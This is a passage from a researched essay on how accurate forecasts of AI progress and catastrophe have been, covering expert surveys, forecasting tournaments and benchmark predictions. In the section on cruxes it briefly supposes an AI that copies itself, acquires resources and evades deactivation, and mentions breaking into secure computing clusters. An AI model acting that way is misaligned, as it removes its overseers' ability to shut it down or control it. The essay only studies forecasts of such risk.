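Most forecasters also raised their probabilities too slowly as the period grew longer. A steady 10% risk every five years compounds to 41% over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵), but people who gave 10% or more for the first five years usually gave a lower 25-year probability than this formula implies. Nuclear specialists' forecasts were closest to the formula.

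This is decent evidence that some 25-year forecasts beat simple rules, but it rests on few events. The only nuclear changes were in India, Pakistan and North Korea. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly and have known warning signs, and they describe the questions as easy and the period as placid. A forecaster in 1997 could see which countries had weapons programmes, but AGI forecasters disagree about what the equivalent would be, so they have less to go on.

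The 1997 group also estimated the probability of nuclear war. Nuclear specialists put the chance within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score over the 10- and 25-year questions would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. The ranking therefore depends on whether a single event happened, as would a ranking of people who forecast AI catastrophe. The 50-year and 100-year forecasts are still open, and the two groups nearly agree on them, at about 30% and 40%.

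### Dates for human-level AI

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, examined 95 such predictions from a collection of public statements assembled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. They reported that experts contradicted each other, and that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

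The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the dataset never recorded who was an expert. Its "expert authority" column described how someone had reached a prediction, and the label covered both experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition and laypeople who relied on experts. Armstrong and Sotala apparently treated the 62 predictions with this label as the experts' and the other 33 as everyone else's. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the mathematician I. J. Good, appeared in both groups. Both authors accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

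| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups' forecasts differ, although Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". The differences don't show which group knows more, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose it as their research field. AGI researchers may have been optimistic before they became experts.

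Other findings from the collection are more reliable. AI Impacts, the research group for which Grace wrote, notes in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* that the predicted dates differ by about a century, which means many must be wrong. Apart from the very oldest, earlier and later predictions also cover a similar range of years from when they were made. The group treats this as weak evidence that forecasters were not learning much from events.

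The failed predictions all expected AI too early, but that was the only error that could be detected in 2012. A prediction that AI would arrive in 1990 had failed by then, while a prediction of 2100 can't be shown to be too late until AI arrives. Counting failures therefore makes early dates look worse than late ones even if both are equally inaccurate. The collection can't be used to test whether intervals were too narrow, because most entries are single dates without a probability. The predictions are also vague, since the people quoted did not share one definition of human-level AI.

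### Forecasts of AI one year ahead

Forecasts about the next year can be checked sooner than longer-range ones. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The questions covered scores on five benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), company revenue, public concern, and the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the answers with what happened. Respondents could add an 80% interval to each numerical forecast, and about a third did.

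| At the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
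| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecaster was close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Revenue was nearly double its forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its forecast. Part of the revenue error arose because the question gave forecasters an outdated starting value. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

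Across all seven questions, 702 of 906 intervals (77%) contained the outcome, close to the 80% that respondents intended. The intervals were clearly too narrow for revenue and somewhat too wide for three of the benchmarks. But all the respondents were forecasting the same seven numbers, so one surprising outcome could fall outside most of their intervals, and seven outcomes are too few to establish that anyone is well calibrated.

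Forecasters did less well on the questions about OpenAI's risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for a higher cybersecurity rating, 30% for a higher rating on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for a higher rating on acting autonomously. All three ratings rose. The mean Brier score of those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time, though three events are too few to draw firm conclusions. A fourth question, on persuasion, was worded clearly enough when the survey opened but could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

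These respondents were not typical. The organisers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Even so, they did not overestimate progress across the board. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, since the group was about right on benchmarks, a naive reading would put the world roughly on course for its 2030 date. But people who agree on next year's test scores can still disagree about how much those scores matter, and respondents who expected such machines after 2030 scored slightly better. The results therefore give no reason to prefer 2030 to a later year.

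Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated nearly every benchmark score and forecast revenue of about $17 billion. In its scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025. The top score then was 74.5%, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

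Over a slightly longer period, the common error was to expect too little progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd says his own March 2025 forecasts were also too slow. The resolved questions from a 2022 tournament, covered in the next section, show the same tendency to underestimate progress.

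The organisers repeated the survey for 2026, but there are no final scores because its questions run to the end of December. Cotra has made interim checks of her own 2026 forecasts. In January she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would report by the end of the year. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. A month later, after METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours. She made this large revision after a single, very uncertain estimate, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and her new guess could prove less accurate than her original forecast.

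Cotra also listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance each of mastering during 2026, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance each. In August, she estimated in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She counted two of the easier tasks as done, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a third, making a simple visual novel, as probably done. She said AI had managed one of the harder tasks "in spirit". Her probabilities implied that AI would master about four easier tasks and one harder task by the end of December, so the August count was ahead of schedule but consistent with them.

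She gave half credit for the harder task, which was to write from scratch a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish. AI had proved more than a dozen open results by then, but several people told her that it could not yet explain its work well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics when she set the task. She is a careful forecaster and was writing only seven months earlier, but she still did not specify whether she meant the ability to prove results or the ability to write them up.

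### Programmers' speed with AI

The clearest example of forecasts getting the direction of an effect wrong comes from a randomised trial METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although almost everyone had expected them to take less time.

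| Who estimated | When | Expected or perceived effect of AI on working time |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | Before the results | 39% less |
| AI researchers | Before the results | 38% less |
| The programmers | Before their tasks | 24% less |
| The programmers | After their tasks | 20% less |
| **Measured result** | | **19% more** |

The question had a definite answer, which METR measured, so vagueness can't explain the errors. The economists and AI researchers made almost the same forecast, and both wrongly expected AI to help, so their agreement was no sign of accuracy. The programmers misjudged AI's effect even after doing the work themselves. All three groups gave single estimates rather than intervals, so the trial can't show whether they were also overconfident. The trial also covered only a few programmers, who knew their projects thoroughly and used the tools of early 2025.

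When METR later studied the same question, it found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). METR thinks these figures are too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. The early forecasts were therefore wrong about the tools of early 2025 but right about the direction of change.

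The update puts the speed-up in coding at about 2 times, based partly on an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 times. The 2025 trial is a reason to distrust such estimates, but not to ignore them. Programmers in that trial thought AI had cut their time to 80% of what they would have needed without it, but it had raised their time to 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, their true speed-up would still be about 2.7 times.

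## Tournaments between trained forecasters and AI specialists

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 people estimated the chances of global disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* distinguishes superforecasters, whose records covered questions up to about two years ahead, from specialists, who had studied the threats. The institute wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who are good at near-term questions tend to hold a particular view of long-term risk.

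Published accounts differ on the size of the groups. A summary by Hadshar and the institute gives the numbers as 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists, but its table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, so the two numbers must be swapped. Only about 30 of the 80 specialists worked on AI.

In the tournament's four stages, participants worked in teams to revise their forecasts and written reasons. They could earn money for accuracy and for persuasion. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, specified that explanations should move other people's views in the right direction. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

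### Estimates of catastrophe and extinction

The table gives the median estimates from Hadshar's summary. A catastrophe means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
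| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, so the groups disagree less, proportionally, over longer periods. Opinions also varied widely within each group. Narayanan and Kapoor get their factor of 100 by comparing a specialist at the upper quartile with a superforecaster at the lower quartile.

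Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The specialists' median was still six times as high, compared with nine times before.

Despite their lower estimates, the superforecasters did not regard AI as a minor problem. They gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4% chance, higher than their estimate for one caused by AI, but they put extinction from nuclear weapons at only 0.074%. Hadshar and the institute report that both groups would give AI more of an extra $10,000, or of the time of 100 new researchers, than any other risk.

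The specialists' 3% may not represent the views of AI researchers in general. About 42% of all the specialists had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement whose members commonly worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that people willing to spend months on such a project were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

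The wording of a question can also greatly change the answer. In a related survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on specialists, who mostly had settled views, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems plausible, but even an effect a hundred thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of ten, which is more than the difference between 0.38% and 3%.

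The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction by 2100. The median was 0.088% for the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% for the top fifth of AI specialists, a group of just five people. Superforecasters were better at predicting others' forecasts mainly because they predicted each other well, and they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

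### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had done so by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

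| Result | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** | |

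Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the specialists' errors were larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million.

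Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants still failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, which favour such methods. The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

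The institute had hoped that near-term accuracy would help show whose long-term estimates to trust. But when it compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of various long-term risks, every correlation was close to zero. The result therefore gives no reason to dismiss either group's risk estimates because of its near-term accuracy. The two could still be related, since 38 questions give only a noisy measure of skill and many of them had nothing to do with AI.

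### How far the AI results favour the specialists

The four AI results look like strong evidence for the specialists. Suppose that someone begins with equal confidence in the two groups' views of AI progress. The ratios in the table measure how much each result should shift that confidence. If the results are independent, the ratios multiply:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The odds are now 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists, which is a probability of 98.5%.

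The four results are not independent, however, because they all depended heavily on how quickly AI models improved between 2022 and 2025. A superforecaster who learned in 2024 that the MATH score had far exceeded expectations would have raised the probability of a high MMLU score well above 7.2%. The correct calculation uses the probability that each group would have given each result after learning the earlier ones.

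The tournament did not collect those probabilities, but a made-up example shows how much they matter. Suppose that, after seeing the MATH result, specialists would have given each of the other three results 60% and superforecasters would have given each 40%. The combined ratio is then 2.3 × 1.5³, or about 8 to 1. If both groups would have considered the other results practically certain by then, the ratio stays at 2.3 to 1. That ratio raises a 50% probability to about 70%, which makes the evidence useful but far from decisive.

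The equal accuracy on all 38 questions also weakens the inference. These four results attract attention because they were surprising, and picking out surprises favours people who expected rapid change. On the climate questions, that expectation led to less accurate forecasts. Different specialists answered the two sets of questions, so the hydrogen forecasts don't count directly against the AI specialists. They do suggest that people who work on a technology tend to expect faster progress than outsiders do, and so will look perceptive whenever progress is fast. For forecasting AI, the AI questions still deserve more weight than the hydrogen price.

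Even if the ratio of 65 to 1 were sound, it would apply only to the speed of AI progress. Someone could consistently accept both the specialists' view of progress and the superforecasters' main reasons for thinking extinction unlikely, such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places.

Questions due in 2030 will provide more evidence, though for some of them one answer would be much stronger evidence than the other. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. AI specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the specialists by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

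### Why neither side persuaded the other

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where no outcome would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried others were.

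The first of these findings may reflect a sincere belief that AI will be safe for ten years and dangerous after that. The second is harder to excuse, because participants were paid to predict each other's views correctly. But overestimating how many people share one's opinion is a common mistake, and it does not show that the opinion is wrong.

Participants also blamed the format. In the comments on the announcement, one said they had usually waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. Teams had about a dozen members, most of whom used anonymous usernames. Another participant said they had never seen a comment thread lead to an exchange in which both people learned something, and would have preferred calls.

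In April and May 2023, the institute ran a more intensive study, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what would change their minds. The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed. The 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists well informed about AI. The organisers expected them to give a probability above 10% to existential catastrophe, which included both extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years.

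Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online, and members of opposite groups spoke one to one every two weeks, usually with a moderator. The sceptics also questioned AI risk experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments much as the other side would have.

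The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. A failure to hear or understand each other is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the groups disagree.

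### Searching for questions that would change minds

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", events that should change people's estimates by happening or not happening by 2030. The organisers turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what the risk of existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The table gives the medians for six questions. Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

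| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Risk if it happens (concerned) | Risk if it happens (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
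| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| The American economy grows by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% |

Each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. If alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned group's median forecast would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's forecast would not change. Rapid economic growth, often discussed in debates about AI, would not change either median.

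The METR question narrowed the gap between the two sides the most. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael, whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart.

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that METR or a similar group finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
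| Risk if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

If evaluators find the abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael will widen to about 30.3 points. If they don't, it will narrow to 19.2. The study takes the geometric mean of the pair's odds for the event, which gives a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, so learning the answer should bring them about one point closer on average. The study's own logarithmic measure of disagreement gives a similar reduction of 5.35%.

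Most of this convergence would come from Yael worrying less if nothing happens. The median sceptic would raise the estimate tenfold, to 1%, if evaluators found these abilities, but sees only a 1% chance that they will. Such a finding would even reassure some concerned participants, because it would mean that evaluators had caught the danger in time.

A question that closed most of the gap would have been surprising. Someone who now puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. The Forecasting Research Institute observes in its summary of the study that if a single question could settle most of the disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

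People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds, which would make a forecaster's list of warning signs a less reliable commitment than it appears. One question was about two AI-caused disasters with large and increasing numbers of deaths. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37%. After about an hour on a version of the same question, it was 17%, below their starting estimate. Concerned participants also often said new AI policies would barely affect their views, but several of them lowered their estimates during the project because of policy developments.

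Most of the questions run until 2030, so only those whose events have already happened can be settled now. The median concerned participant gave a 10% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems, and the median sceptic gave 20%. AI has since proved open theorems, which suggests a "yes", subject to the question's detailed criteria. But the participants' forecasts imply that this answer would matter little, with medians of 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics if it happened.

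The METR question could be hard to settle because the answer may depend on what counts as evading deactivation. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether it would be enough for an AI's surviving copies to start new ones automatically, or whether the AI would have to be able to break into secure private computing clusters, which is much harder.

### Different views of how the world changes

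The two groups' views were closer than their headline estimates. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They also gave similar probabilities that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being within the next thousand years, and disagreed mainly about when this would happen.

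| When serious harm from AI first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The columns need not add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. The median probability of society making that choice was 20.4% among sceptics and 4% among the concerned.

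Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to habits of thought that have little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics thought this of the claim that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned participants thought it of the claim that humanity would survive alongside something much cleverer.

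Teshi, a concerned participant in the study, said that sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants list the things that must go right for it to survive. Suppose there are five steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it. The first method gives a 3% risk of extinction, and the second gives 97%. Better forecasts of each step would not remove this difference unless the two sides also agreed on what happens when a step fails. A sceptic who expects society to recover from most failures and a concerned participant who expects most failures to be fatal could assign the same probability to every event before 2030 and still disagree about 2100.

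## How experts state their confidence

The tournaments relied on a few dozen AI specialists who had weeks or months to think. Surveys reach far more people but take less of their time, and small changes in a question can move the answers by decades. By repeating a survey, researchers can see how people revise their forecasts, which provides a partial check on those forecasts long before AGI arrives.

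### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 people, and 352 (21%) responded, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2023 it invited authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) responded. The table gives the combined forecasts from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues).

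| Survey | Respondents | Even chance that machines outperform people at every task | Even chance that machines outperform people in every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date is for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is for "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. The two dates were 69 years apart in the 2023 survey and more than 60 years apart in the earlier surveys, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, since occupations consist of tasks.

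Sarma and colleagues say the date is later because full automation also requires economic deployment, although both questions told respondents to consider what is feasible and ignore adoption. Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest in their 2024 preprint that some respondents may have missed this instruction. In addition, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about jobs came after questions on truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind.

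The answers also depended on whether the survey asked for a year or a probability. Half the respondents named the years by which the chance of machines outperforming people at every task would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of this happening within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, which produced the published date of 2047.

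Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. This is different from taking the date that the middle respondent gave. Suppose three researchers put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 95%, 40% and 30%. The average is 55%, so the combined forecast reaches 50% before 2040, even though two of the three think transformative AI will probably come later. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

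With so many respondents, sampling error is small compared with these effects. The 2023 survey has a narrower margin of error than the 2022 survey because more people answered it, but Grace and colleagues caution that individual forecasts had not converged. A reader who sees only "2047" with a narrow margin of error could easily think that researchers agree.

Wording also affected the estimates of disaster. Different groups of respondents answered three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

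| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The survey's median estimate was 5% for extinction caused by AI advances and 10% for extinction caused by losing control of AI. The second outcome is one form of the first, so it can't be more likely. Naming a mechanism may make an outcome easier to imagine. No individual contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version of the question, but a politician who quotes either figure is quoting a number that partly reflects how the question was worded.

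Some of the survey's narrower questions already have answers. In 2023 the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050. AI Impacts ran another round with over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, and Todd reports that the median estimate for this task was then about 2054. In September 2026, the same month AI Impacts posted the 2024 results, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI agents to one of these problems, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A calibrated forecaster's median is too late half the time, so one early arrival doesn't prove that the researchers were badly calibrated, but their median did little to help anyone prepare for this event.

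### The standing panel and the Richter scale

The 2050 date for AGI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of the same people run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe recruiting 339 experts whom policymakers might plausibly consult, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Tetlock co-wrote the paper, as did Arvind Narayanan, who had argued that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy.

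In Wave 8 of the panel, in April and May 2026, experts estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming the panel does reach that agreement before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The experts were not asked directly when AGI would arrive.

The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Including it gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and 20% by 2039. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions, but they show that "the median expert expects AGI by 2050" is too strong a summary.

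In the same wave, respondents estimated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale. The election forecaster Nate Silver devised it to rank technologies by their broad social impact. The table gives the average probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute reported.

| Level in 2040 | Comparison | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | Credit cards (level 7, "technology of the decade") | 30% | 34.5% |
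| 8, "technology of the century" | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, "technology of the millennium" | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, "technology of the epoch" | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined probability of 35%. This is not quite a forecast of transformative AI as Karnofsky defines it, because his definition requires a larger change than the printing press, which Murphy and colleagues also use as an example of level 9.

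The 35% is also well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the panel's other answers. Experts may think AI can transform society before it meets the panel's demanding definition of AGI. The gap may also exist partly because the Richter figures are averages and the AGI figures are medians. If most experts say 20% and a few say 90%, the average will be higher than the median.

Panelists had answered the Richter question nine months earlier, in the summer of 2025. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of these experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 in 2025 to level 8 in 2026. Their median year for AGI was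 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than the specialists.

LEAP has also had wording problems. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the experts had forecast what share of panelists would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best description of the world. Someone certain that exactly 23% would choose it should put the chance of a majority choosing it at zero. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised this presentation, and the institute has since reworded the result as a forecast of the panel's answers.

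On many questions, panelists can give a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median. Murphy and colleagues used these answers to separate each expert's own uncertainty from the disagreement between experts, and found that each accounted for about half of the total variance. The typical expert's own distribution is therefore about 70% as wide as the whole panel's (√0.49 = 0.7). An expert who thinks the others are equally well informed should ask whether their own distribution is wide enough. When asked for the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%.

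Early results suggest that the panel, like the participants in the 2022 tournament, underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. The model solved five of only 15 problems, and the four best earlier models had already solved three between them. The evidence from mathematics is stronger. The median expert in 2025 expected AI to score 75% on the FrontierMath test by 2030, and Todd reports a score of 94% by September 2026.

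### Checking how forecasts change

A rational forecaster's probability should not drift predictably in one direction, because today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates the forecaster expects to hold later. Someone who gives AGI by 2040 a 30% chance but expects to say 40% next year should say 40% now.

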